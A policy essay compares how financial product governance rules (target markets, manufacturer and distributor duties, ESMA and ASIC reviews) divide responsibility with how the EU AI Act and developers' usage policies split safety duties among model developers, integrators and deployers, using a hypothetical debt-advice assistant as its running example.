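# Dividing safety duties between general-purpose AI developers and the firms that deploy their models: lessons from financial product governance

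## Two supply chains and the problem they share

Product governance rules require financial firms to design, sell and review each product for a defined group of customers. They divide these duties between the firm that makes the product and the firm that sells it. Such rules took effect in the EU, the UK and Australia between 2018 and 2023, and together they cover much of what an ordinary household buys from banks, insurers and fund companies.

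General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reach the public through a chain that looks much the same. One company trains the model, others build products on it, and others offer those products to customers. When a product causes harm, lawmakers have to decide which of these companies should have prevented it. Financial regulators have been making that kind of decision for years, but their answer may not carry over to AI, because an insurer knows what a policy is for when writing it, while a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot list the uses customers will find for it.

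### From checking the sale to checking the design

Mis-selling means selling people a product that does not suit them. The most expensive British case concerned payment protection insurance, a policy that promised to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks and other lenders sold tens of millions of these policies alongside loans and credit cards, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Many buyers could never have made a successful claim, because they were self-employed or retired, or already had a medical condition that the policy excluded. Firms have since paid more than £38 billion in redress.

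Some salespeople misled their customers, and some lenders added the policy without asking. But customers could be harmed even when nobody lied. An insurer could write a policy that excluded the self-employed, state the exclusion in the documents, and supply the policy to a bank that offered it to every borrower. Both firms could then point to something they had done properly.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators assumed that customers were safe if the sales process was fair and the firm clearly disclosed the product's features. That assumption holds only for customers who read the documents and can weigh what is in them. Advice at the point of sale also has limits. Many people buy without it, an adviser on commission has a reason to recommend the product, and even an honest adviser cannot fix a product that is poor value for everyone. A regulator that inspects sales also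 tends to step in only after the product has reached many people.

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, therefore added duties earlier in a product's life and left the disclosure rules in place. Most of what it needed was already in its guidance for providers and distributors, which explained what broad principles, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence, meant for each kind of firm. A provider should work out which customers a product was likely to suit, stress-test it to see how those customers might fare in different market conditions, and later compare actual sales with the plan. A distributor should not sell a product it did not understand well enough. After the crisis, the authority turned parts of this guidance into binding rules.

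The EU adopted the idea with little examination. Its three financial supervisory authorities published a joint position in 2013, and lawmakers then added product governance to the investment directive and copied it, largely unchanged, into the insurance directive. The Commission's first drafts of the two directives did not include it, and the Commission did no cost-benefit analysis for insurance beforehand. Much of the evidence on how the rules work has therefore come from supervisors' later checks on firms.

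All these regimes use the same few roles. A manufacturer is the firm that creates, develops or designs a financial product; Australian law calls it the issuer. A distributor is the firm that offers, recommends or sells the product to customers. The target market is the group of customers whose needs, characteristics and objectives the manufacturer designs the product to meet. The manufacturer defines this group, the distributor keeps sales within it, and both monitor what happens afterwards. The duties are split this way because the manufacturer understands how the product behaves and the distributor meets the people who buy it.

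MiFID II, the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, has applied to investments such as funds, bonds and derivatives since January 2018. The Insurance Distribution Directive followed in October 2018. The UK wrote both sets of duties into its own rulebook and kept them after leaving the EU. In October 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority, which had replaced the Financial Services Authority, tightened the insurance rules to require manufacturers to show that their policies gave fair value. Australia's design and distribution obligations took effect the same month. The UK's broader Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and extends product duties to areas the earlier rules left out, such as consumer credit.

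### The chain behind an AI product

Suppose a company sells online access to a general-purpose model, an AI model that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A software firm pays for access and builds a debt-advice assistant. It writes the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, connects it to a budget calculator and to material on repayment law, and designs the user interface. A lender offers the assistant in its app to customers who have fallen behind on their payments. One customer, who owes money on two credit cards, a car loan and the rent, asks which to pay first.

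The company that trained the model is the model developer. The software firm is an integrator, a firm that builds an application on someone else's model. The lender is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI application in its own work or offers it to its customers. The person with the debts is the end user. Relative to the developer, the integrator and the deployer are both downstream firms. Writers on the subject use these terms differently. For instance, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the software firm the deployer and the lender the user.

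Knowledge and control are divided along the chain. The developer has the training records and test results, and it knows many of the ways the model fails. It can retrain the model, make it refuse certain requests, or cut a customer off, but it does not know what its customers will do with the model. The software firm knows what the assistant is for and can rewrite its instructions or remove a tool. It cannot see how the developer trained the model, and Reed and colleagues note that such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. The lender knows which customers are in arrears and which of them are ill or have just lost a job. It decides who gets the assistant and when a member of staff should take over. The end user knows her own circumstances better than the three firms do, but she can only decide whether to follow the advice.

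Suppose, for example, that the model tends to stop following its standing instructions in very long conversations. The developer knows this but considers it minor. The software firm has instructed the assistant always to put rent ahead of credit cards, because people can lose their homes over missed rent, and has tested this successfully in short exchanges. The lender knows that people in debt write at length. None of the three tells the others what it knows, and after forty messages the assistant recommends paying off the card before the rent.

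Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated firm such as the lender may be unaware of a risk that other firms have built into its system. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so that it does not show until the system is in use. Better paperwork would help with the first problem but much less with the other two. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole regulatory burden on any one party makes that party answer for things it can neither know nor control.

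AI did not always have this problem so acutely. A firm that builds a credit-scoring model builds it for lending and often works with the lender, so both can foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder with general-purpose models. Many final uses are hard or impossible for the developer to foresee, and even where it can guess the field of use, the model's complexity makes particular outcomes unpredictable. This matters legally because courts seldom hold anyone liable for unforeseeable harm. They do not, for example, hold telephone makers responsible for crimes planned by telephone.

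The telephone comparison flatters developers somewhat, and Wang and colleagues do not use it to excuse them. Developers keep access to the core of the system and can control what they release. They are also few, and everybody downstream depends on them. A telephone maker could not change the behaviour of every handset overnight, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can do roughly that. (The point is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot call those copies back.)

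The software firm is hard to place in the financial chain because it resembles both a distributor and a manufacturer. It carries another firm's product to the customer, but a bank selling payment protection insurance did not rewrite the policy. The software firm designs something with a purpose, and that design decides much of how the product behaves.

### How the EU AI Act sorts these firms

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most developed attempt to write such a chain into law. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) write in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that lawmakers first built the Act around AI systems used in a particular context, with the system's provider as the main accountable party. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, they added a parallel set of rules for the underlying models. The resulting Act has three layers: providers of general-purpose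 models, providers of AI systems, and deployers.

The definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, fit the debt-advice example fairly well. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system if the assistant carries its name. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system "under its authority". The borrower has no role because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act also defines a "distributor" as a firm that passes a system along the supply chain without being its provider or importer, which has little to do with the distributor in financial regulation.

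One company can hold two of these roles at once, as a developer does when it runs a chatbot on its own model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that obligations may then apply at both levels. A firm can also change role by modifying what it receives. *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, describes this as a metamorphosis from deployer to provider. Many real chains are more complicated than the example. Meyers and colleagues cite products that combine several models, and cloud platforms that host large numbers of models and are hardly mentioned in the Act.

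How much the software firm and the lender must do depends mainly on whether the assistant counts as high-risk. That status covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include judging a person's creditworthiness. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. An assistant that only explains repayment options probably falls outside the list. If the lender also wants it to estimate whether a customer could afford a new loan, it probably falls inside. DLA Piper (2026) treats the reach of the creditworthiness category as the main classification question for financial services. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes exemptions for listed uses where the system does little, such as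 performing a narrow procedural task. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026.

When a system is classed as high-risk, both downstream firms have duties. The provider of the system must monitor it after release, keep logs and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and report incidents.

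These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a few days before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the grace period for older models, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

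| Date | What begins to apply | Who is affected in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first prohibitions, a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI | Software firm and lender |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on models; transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Model developer and software firm |
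| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; deadline for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 to mark synthetic content | Software firm, if its assistant was already on sale |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models released before 2 August 2025 | Model developer, if its model is that old |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, creditworthiness among them | Software firm and lender, if the assistant judges creditworthiness |
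| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Nobody |

As of December 2026, the EU regulates model developers more fully than the firms further down the chain. The developer already has to document its model and inform the firms that build on it, and it has further duties if the model is among the most capable. The firms that know what the assistant is for have another year, and possibly longer, before the high-risk rules apply to them. Under the transition rule in the Omnibus, a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The rule does not specify whether a new version of the underlying model, which the developer may supply without any action by the software firm, counts as such a change. Financial law already applies, so a UK lender that offers the assistant today owes its customers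 the Consumer Duty, regardless of who trained the model.

Some safety duties do seem to belong with the developer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content more reliably than dozens of downstream firms each building an overlapping safeguard. Neither task requires the developer to know whether the model is giving debt advice or writing poems. But they also argue that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once a model is in a particular product with particular tools. The advice about the rent was one such risk. The division of labour therefore depends, for each duty, on whether a developer can perform it without knowing how the model will be used.

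## Defining the target market of a financial product

Every later duty in product governance refers back to the target market. Without a defined target market, a distributor cannot keep sales within it, and neither the distributor nor the manufacturer can check afterwards whether the product reached the right people. Defining it depends heavily on knowing in advance what customers will do with the product, and a model developer lacks that knowledge.

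The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national supervisors of investment firms in the EU. ESMA's *Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2023), which update a 2017 version, divide the task of defining a target market between manufacturers and distributors. The manufacturer usually doesn't meet the final customers, so it describes a potential target market based on what it knows about the product and similar ones. The distributor uses this description to define the actual target market, the clients to whom it will offer the product.

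### What the manufacturer writes down

One of ESMA's worked examples is a structured product, an investment whose return follows a formula based on other assets. It lasts six years and depends on the share prices of a bank, an oil company and a technology company. If all three shares end above their starting price, the investor gets the original money back plus the average gain. If at least one has fallen, but none by more than half, the investor gets back only the original money. If any share has fallen by more than half, the investor loses the same percentage as the worst share.

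Suppose an investor puts in €10,000. If the three shares rise by 10, 20 and 30 percent, she receives €12,000. If two shares double and the third falls by 10 percent, she receives €10,000. If two double and the third falls by 60 percent, she receives €4,000, even though the three shares rose by about 47 percent on average.

ESMA requires the manufacturer to describe the intended buyers under five headings. The manufacturer may add other headings but may not drop or merge any of the five.

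The first criterion is the type of client. EU law divides clients into retail clients, professional clients and eligible counterparties (mostly banks and other large institutions that need little protection). The structured product is open to all three, so this criterion excludes nobody.

The knowledge and experience category covers what clients should understand and what they should have done before. Extensive knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of experience. Buyers of the structured product should already have invested directly in such products. They should also understand what moves share prices and know that the bank behind the product's components could fail.

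Under the "financial situation" category, the manufacturer states how much target clients can afford to lose and whether they might have to pay in more than they invested. For this product, clients must be able to lock their money away for six years and afford to lose all of it.

Risk tolerance is a person's attitude to risk, which may not match their means. Some people with very little money enjoy a gamble, for example. Manufacturers must explain the labels they use, such as "conservative" or "speculative", because another firm in the chain may use the same word differently. Buyers of the structured product must be willing to risk their whole investment and to give up the benefits of diversification in return for limited protection against a fall.

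The "objectives and needs" category covers what clients want to achieve with their money and by when, including any sustainability aims the product is compatible with. The structured product is for people who want growth over six years and expect none of the three shares to halve in value.

A person can pass four of these tests and fail the other. A retired engineer might have owned structured products for years, have ample savings and be comfortable with risk, but need this money for a house in three years. The product is wrong for him, but a single overall score might not show it.

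The manufacturer also has to consider the negative target market, the clients for whom the product is unsuitable. For the structured product, these are people who lack the required knowledge and experience, cannot tolerate the risk, or need the money within six years. Sometimes the negative market is everyone outside the positive one. Otherwise, some people fall in neither market because the manufacturer neither designed the product for them nor ruled it out for them.

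Finally, the manufacturer proposes a distribution strategy. ESMA's example recommends selling the structured product to retail clients only with advice, so that an adviser can check whether each client fits. A manufacturer that can choose its distributors should try to pick ones whose clients and services match the target market.

Manufacturers should define the target market in more detail for more complex products. In ESMA's example, the target market for an ordinary share in a large European carmaker is investors with basic knowledge of shares, at least a medium risk tolerance and the ability to bear the loss of their whole investment, and the share can be sold through every sales channel. The target market for contracts for difference, which are risky bets on price movements, can include only people who seek high risk and are prepared to lose money on average. A manufacturer that finds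 no such market should not release the product. Similar products may share one target market if the firm checks that each product belongs in the group, but ESMA expects individual definitions for some of the more complex ones.

When defining the target market, the manufacturer tests how the product would perform in bad conditions, and may have to narrow the market if the losses are severe. It also checks whether the charges are compatible with the target clients' needs. If they are not, it has to change the charges or reconsider the market. CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* describes a deal between EU negotiators that would have gone further, requiring firms to compare a product's total costs with those of its peers and refuse to approve products whose costs they could not justify. The European Parliament unexpectedly rejected the package on 12 November 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament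 stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members objected to too much bureaucracy and too little protection.

### How the distributor refines it

The distributor works through the same five headings with its actual clients in mind. If the manufacturer writes "average investor", the distributor should usually divide this into narrower categories that match the questions it asks its clients. It might also turn a general statement about risk tolerance into a maximum percentage loss.

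The distributor may not depart from the manufacturer's fundamental decisions or copy them without thought. ESMA wants a dedicated check every time, even if the distributor then decides to use the manufacturer's definition unchanged. For complex products, the distributor should consider whether it also needs to see the analyses behind the definition. It should not offer a product that will never suit its clients.

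The distributor has more freedom over the distribution strategy. It can require advice where the manufacturer did not. It can also sell a product without advice to a particular group of clients, even if the manufacturer wanted the product sold with advice. ESMA expects the distributor to do a thorough analysis before selling without advice in this way, and the distributor has to tell the manufacturer.

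How well a distributor can apply the five headings depends on how it sells. An adviser asks about a client's finances, aims and attitude to risk. A trading platform that tests only whether clients understand a product usually has information under one heading, knowledge and experience. A firm that only carries out orders usually lacks even that. If such a firm sells the structured product, it does not know whether the buyer can afford to lose the money, even if the manufacturer carefully specified that requirement.

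ESMA allows complex products to be sold this way but asks for extra measures. The distributor might avoid advertising the product, keep it away from the top of search results, or show it only to clients who ask for it by name. The distributor still has these duties even if it warns clients that it cannot assess whether the product fits them.

### When a sale outside the target market is allowed

A target market describes a group, while an adviser's suitability test applies to one person, so the two can give different results. For example, an adviser may reasonably put a small amount of a risky product into a cautious client's portfolio if the portfolio as a whole still suits the client.

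ESMA allows sales outside the positive target market for diversification or hedging (buying one investment to offset the risk of another). Neither purpose can excuse a mismatch in client type or, when the firm is giving advice, in knowledge and experience. A small holding may make a product's risk tolerable without helping the client understand the product.

Sales outside the target market can also happen when a client asks for a product unprompted and the firm knows too little to judge the fit. Firms should decide beforehand how to handle this. ESMA mentions the option of blocking clients in the negative target market and letting those in the grey area go ahead.

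Sales into the negative target market should be rare and need a stronger justification. The distributor must disclose them to the client and report them to the manufacturer, even when the purpose is diversification. If sales outside the target market become common, the distributor should ask whether the target market was wrong or whether it is selling the product in the wrong way.

### A product with several uses

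All this assumes that a product does roughly the same thing for everyone who buys it, which is not true of options. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only the price paid for the option, but someone who sells the right to buy a share they don't own can in principle lose an unlimited amount. If the seller already owns the share, the risk is much lower, because they can hand it over.

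In its example on options, ESMA concludes that the target market should depend on how the client uses the option. It sets out six uses and the knowledge, experience, capacity for loss, risk tolerance and objectives required for each. The firm in the example controls access to each use. Clients with a basic account cannot trade options. To buy an option, a client with an advanced account must pass a test and accept a description of the target market for that use. To sell options, the client must also pass another test, sign an agreement and answer questions from the firm.

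This part of the guidelines comes closest to the problem of a general-purpose AI model. The approach works because options have only a few main uses, all familiar, and the trading platform can see which one the client has chosen before the trade goes through.

### ESMA's 2021 review

In 2021, 26 national authorities in the European Economic Area checked how firms were applying these rules under the earlier version of the guidelines (ESMA, 2022). They examined 214 firms, 115 of them banks and 99 investment firms. ESMA classifies 15 as manufacturers, 122 as distributors and 73 as both, but does not explain the other four. Each authority chose its own firms, using criteria such as client numbers, market share and evidence from earlier investigations. Several inspected firms by video as well as reading their documents.

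Firms generally defined a target market using the five headings. But ESMA found that in some cases the definition was a formality, with too little detail and terms that the firm had not clearly defined. Some firms also chose distribution strategies that would not reach the people they had described.

ESMA's *Review of the Guidelines on MiFID II product governance requirements* (2022), a consultation paper published on the same day, reports that some firms merged financial situation with risk tolerance, which makes it easy to miss a client who likes risk but cannot afford losses. Several reduced risk tolerance to the summary risk score from a standard EU disclosure document, and so left out risks that the score does not capture, such as changes in exchange rates. Several also graded complexity too crudely, often sorting products only into "complex" and "non-complex", which does not show how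 much detail each product's target market needs. Some put all equity funds in one group with one target market, although a fund of large global companies and a fund of small companies in a single developing country carry very different risks. Some set no target market for certain simpler products that they sold only by carrying out clients' orders, although the rules cover every product.

Distribution strategies often had just as little detail. Many firms stated only whether they would sell the product with or without advice. That can be enough for a simple product with a broad market, but not for a complex product intended for a small group and sold without advice, because nothing in the strategy steers the product towards that group.

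Distributors sometimes had only the manufacturer's finished description of the target market, without the analysis behind it. Some applied the exception for diversification too broadly, including clients of the wrong type or without the necessary knowledge. Firms often gave little or no explanation of their choices, and it was often unclear how manufacturers had used their tests for bad market conditions. Some firms reviewed products too rarely or too narrowly, and a significant number of distributors sent reports to manufacturers only on request.

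ESMA did not say how many firms had each fault, and the authorities did not choose firms at random, so we cannot use the review to estimate how common the faults were across the market. The review shows that a firm can fill in all five headings and still produce a description that is little use to a distributor. The 2023 guidelines address many of these findings directly, and their ban on merging headings, for example, comes from the review.

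### What ASIC found in Australia

Australian issuers must set out each product's target market, and any conditions on its distribution, in a document called a target market determination. *Design and distribution obligations* (2023), Report 762 of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), describes a review of these documents for investment products.

ASIC started with about 3,650 funds. It compared their determinations with data on returns, volatility and holdings to find possible mismatches, then examined about 75 funds more closely. It also reviewed 35 offers of other investments, such as company shares and debentures, and followed up reports of misconduct. By May 2023 it had issued 26 interim stop orders, which halt sales of a product, and many had several causes.

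| Problem | Stop orders, out of 26 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable risk profile | 21 | A high-risk product was aimed at people with a medium risk tolerance |
| Unsuitable investment period or withdrawal needs | 18 | The target market included people who needed to make withdrawals, although the product did not allow any before the end of its term |
| Target market too broad or unclear | 15 | A product that paid little or no income was "potentially" appropriate for people seeking income |
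| Missing or unsuitable distribution conditions | 13 | A product with a very narrow target market had no limits on how firms could sell it |
| Misuse of a template | 13 | An issuer kept a template's pre-set limit of 25 percent of an investor's portfolio for a single asset |
| Too large a share of the investor's portfolio | 10 | A fund of very small companies was aimed at people investing up to 75 percent of their portfolio |

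The word "potentially" came from a template by the Financial Services Council, an industry body. ASIC objected because someone who is potentially in the target market is neither in it nor outside it, so a distributor cannot tell whether to sell to them. The report describes the 15 target markets in this group as too broad in its summary and as unclear in its main text. In practice, both faults leave almost nobody clearly excluded.

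Precise measures could also be misleading. In ten of the cases, the issuer had relied solely on the Standard Risk Measure, an industry score based on how many years out of twenty an investment will probably lose money. The score doesn't measure the size of those losses, so a fund that lends to individuals could make a small profit for nineteen years, lose most of its money in the twentieth, and still look safe. One fund that used the measure held direct loans, property developments and stakes in private businesses, and used strategies that could amplify its losses. After ASIC stepped in, the issuer limited the target market to people with a "very high" risk and return profile.

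Other issuers judged their products by comparison with something worse. A share fund might be a little more likely than its benchmark to preserve investors' capital, and the issuer would then include people whose aim was to preserve their capital, although neither the fund nor the benchmark was suitable for that. Five stop orders concerned issuers that asked customers to certify for themselves that they were in the target market. ASIC considered this the firms' job. (ESMA's options example also asks clients to accept a description of the target market, but only alongside a test of their knowledge.)

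ASIC looked for mismatches and concentrated on the funds where it found them, so its 26 orders do not show how often issuers fail. It also reported that issuers generally matched risk profiles to their products sensibly. The corrections issuers made are more informative than the number of orders. The issuer of the small-companies fund cut the fund's maximum share of an investor's portfolio from 75 percent to 10 percent after ASIC intervened. The issuer already knew what the fund held, so it could have set the limit at 10 percent from the start.

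Similar problems have since appeared in private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses. ASIC's *Advancing Australia’s public and private markets* mentions stop orders on several target market determinations for these funds. The trade publication ifa's *regulator flags advised distribution of private credit for 2026 review* covers an ASIC review in which 16 retail private credit funds sold through advisers and three did not. Only two specified that clients should receive personal advice.

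### Sustainability and the 2026 statement

A more recent EU review examined how well firms specify any sustainability aims that a product is compatible with, which has been a required part of defining the target market since 2022. ESMA (2026) published a statement on the review in May, based on checks by 29 national authorities in 2024 and 2025. The sample was 245 firms, although the published split of 153 banks and 89 investment firms adds up to 242.

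Most firms had found some way to include sustainability aims in their target markets. The level of detail varied considerably, and some definitions were too general for matching products to what clients wanted. Other firms were still developing a process.

Firms' work on the negative target market was weaker still. A product with sustainability features does not need a negative target market on this point, because people with no interest in sustainability can buy it too. In ESMA's *Integration of sustainability within the MiFID II product governance requirements* (2024), the European Commission confirmed that firms must consider whether a product without such features conflicts with some clients' sustainability aims, though they may conclude that it does not. A fund that holds coal companies, for example, would be a poor match for a client who wants to avoid high-emission businesses. Only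 a few firms were considering such conflicts.

Insufficient detail was a problem in both reviews, but the 2026 findings do not prove that firms had learned nothing since 2021. The sustainability rules were new and difficult, data were often missing, and lawmakers were already revising the wider framework. ESMA therefore asked national authorities to favour dialogue over enforcement, except for clear breaches or mis-selling.

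### Why manufacturers prefer vague definitions

The most obvious reason for a manufacturer to define a target market broadly is to sell more. A fund suitable for 75 percent of someone's savings can take in far more money than one suitable for 10 percent, and distributors should not normally sell to any group the manufacturer excludes.

A vague definition is also harder to breach. If the target market is "investors seeking growth", hardly any sale falls outside it. The distributor then has few exceptions to justify or report, and the manufacturer sees few signs that anything is wrong. If the firm instead writes "people who can lock up their money for six years and afford to lose all of it", a supervisor or a customer's lawyer can later judge its sales against that standard.

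Detail also costs money, whereas grouping products or using templates lets a firm cover many products with one piece of work. When ESMA proposed in 2022 that firms should document the choices they made, Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, which represents Germany's banking associations, replied that documenting all of them would greatly increase record-keeping. It also wanted firms to be free to use only numerical criteria, or only qualitative ones, particularly for simple or low-risk products.

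Not every argument for less detail is self-serving. ESMA's stakeholder group warned that if manufacturers define target markets too finely, only distributors in the same corporate group will be able to use them. An independent distributor buys from many manufacturers and cannot ask its clients a different set of questions for each one. The group estimated that the level of detail in ESMA's examples would produce at least 10 to 15 categories for knowledge and experience alone. Broader categories would also make it easier for distributors to send useful information back to manufacturers. This reasoning seems right to me, but it supports common categories with clear definitions and does not justify a word like "potentially".

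The stakeholder group also feared that strict rules would leave ordinary investors with too few products to choose from. ESMA answered that national authorities had not seen this in the 2021 review. ESMA was more worried about firms selling complex products to the mass market.

A vague target market definition does the most damage when the distributor cannot make up for it. An adviser can still ask the client about her savings and plans. A platform that only carries out orders has no such information and relies on the manufacturer's definition, so if that is vague, neither firm has decided who should not buy the product. A supervisor may struggle to notice this from the paperwork alone. ASIC could challenge the 75 percent figure because it knew what the fund held and could work out how risky those holdings were.

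## Stating what a general-purpose model is for

ESMA could write a separate target market for each use of an option because it listed only six uses. A general-purpose model has far more. In *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) reported that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was running in more than 600 applications, which together had over 100 intended purposes. They added that EU product law assumes every product has an intended purpose, while the purpose of a general-purpose model is open by definition.

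A developer that wanted to imitate a fund manager would have to write either one description loose enough to fit every customer or hundreds of narrow ones that would soon be out of date. Wang and colleagues explain why the loose description would achieve little. AI systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or ranking job candidates, mostly help someone make a decision, so they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency. A general model can do that too, but it can also write children's stories, which might contain unsuitable material, or computer code, which might have security flaws. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power behind it, and those are of little help in predicting who might get hurt. Wang and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate uses. EU law already does this for high-risk systems, so somebody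 has to state what each system is for.

### Intended purpose in EU law

Under the AI Act, providers classify their own systems by comparing each system's intended purpose with the list of high-risk uses, though national authorities can overrule them. Classification is fairly easy for a tool that ranks job applicants and much harder for an office assistant that will attempt almost any task.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The system is then high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission would look at the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising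 and technical documents.

Excluding a use in the terms is not enough to avoid high-risk classification. Suppose the developer in the running example also sells an office assistant. Its terms forbid customers from using the assistant to judge anyone's creditworthiness, but its website features a bank that uses it to sort loan applications by creditworthiness. Under the draft, the assistant would still be high-risk because the developer promotes the use it claims to exclude. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

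Fund managers have reasons to keep a target market vague, but AI providers would have an incentive to describe their systems precisely, because a vague description would bring the heaviest set of duties. The strength of that incentive will depend on the final text and on enforcement. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

The high-risk category covers systems, not models, so a developer that sells only access to its model has no system to classify. A developer that sells its own chatbot or office assistant must state what that system is for.

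The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the rule, as lawmakers amended it in 2026, for firms that change a system's intended purpose. If the change makes the system high-risk, the firm becomes its provider in law. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the new one by supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

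A careful exclusion therefore keeps a provider's system out of the high-risk category, and the provider owes no help under this rule to a firm that ignores the exclusion. The software firm in the running example could use the same clause to rule out judging creditworthiness. If the lender used the system for that anyway, the lender would become the provider. That seems fair when the lender has made a deliberate choice, but the lender would then take on the new duties without the records it needs, and it may have the least technical skill of the firms involved.

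Another paragraph of the same article requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, and it has no such exemption. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, finds it unclear whether a provider that has excluded high-risk uses still has to help under this paragraph. He also asks what form an exclusion must take and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards.

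Many changes of purpose involve no deliberate choice. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some start asking it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody decided to buy a recruitment system, and it is unclear whether the company has become the provider of one. If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many ordinary employers will cross it. An AI agent, which plans and acts with little supervision, could even start a high-risk use that no person had chosen.

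Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a high threshold. His examples still expose a weakness in the rule, which depends on what somebody intended even though nobody in these cases intended anything in particular.

### Where the debt-advice assistant crosses the line

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define an evaluation of creditworthiness as an assessment of a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations. A system that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk, but one that helps them fill in the application is not, even if it tells them how particular answers could affect their chances. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category systems that only handle complaints about loan decisions, and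 systems that a lender uses solely to monitor its risks internally after granting credit.

On this reading, the assistant is not high-risk as long as it only explains which debt to pay first. It would become high-risk if it also estimated how much each customer can afford to pay per month and the lender used that estimate to decide who gets a larger credit limit. The Commission counts a larger credit limit among the essential services that the rule protects.

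A harder case is a lender that uses the same figure to decide which borrowers get longer to repay an existing loan. None of the Commission's examples quite matches this use. The definition seems to cover it, and the exception for internal monitoring probably does not apply, because the decision affects the customer directly.

In both cases the borrower might see the same screen as before, but the lender now uses the output differently. The software firm may know nothing about the change, and the developer is even further removed from the lender.

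### What three developers allow

Developers already publish something that looks like a target market in their usage policies, which set out what customers may and may not do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply one set of rules to all its services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, and gives guidelines for certain other cases, such as consumer chatbots and products for minors. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains when the high-risk requirements apply. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is mainly a list of bans, some with conditions.

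| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibitions | Weapons development, promotion of self-harm, real-money gambling and others | Universal prohibitions, but no ban on any industry as such | Aiding violent extremism, self-harm or illegal activity, and others |
| Advice in fields such as law and finance | A tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence needs appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Legal and financial output for consumers needs human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved | The clause on high-risk domains covers decisions and does not mention advice |
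| Automated decisions and actions | Human review of high-stakes actions in 12 areas, including credit, medicine and housing | Human oversight of high-risk uses that face consumers | Human supervision of decisions that materially harm people's rights, for example in finance or healthcare |
| What the clauses leave open | What counts as "appropriate" involvement | Dealings between businesses, where the high-risk requirements do not apply | What the supervisor must do |

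The same debt-advice assistant gets three different answers. If it ran on an OpenAI model, the software firm would have to check whether debt advice requires a licence in the lender's country. In the UK it generally does, but the regulator authorises the firm that gives the advice. OpenAI's policy does not specify whether an authorised lender counts as a "licensed professional" or whether a qualified person must take part. If the assistant could also set up payments, doing so might count as a high-stakes action that needs human review.

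If the assistant were built on an Anthropic model, it would need human oversight and a notice about AI because it gives financial help to consumers. Those requirements would probably not apply if the lender's staff used it to prepare for phone calls and the customer never saw its output. Google's clause would apply only if the assistant, without human supervision, made a decision that harmed the customer's rights, such as refusing a payment holiday. Advising her to pay her credit card before her rent is not such a decision, although she could lose her flat by following the advice.

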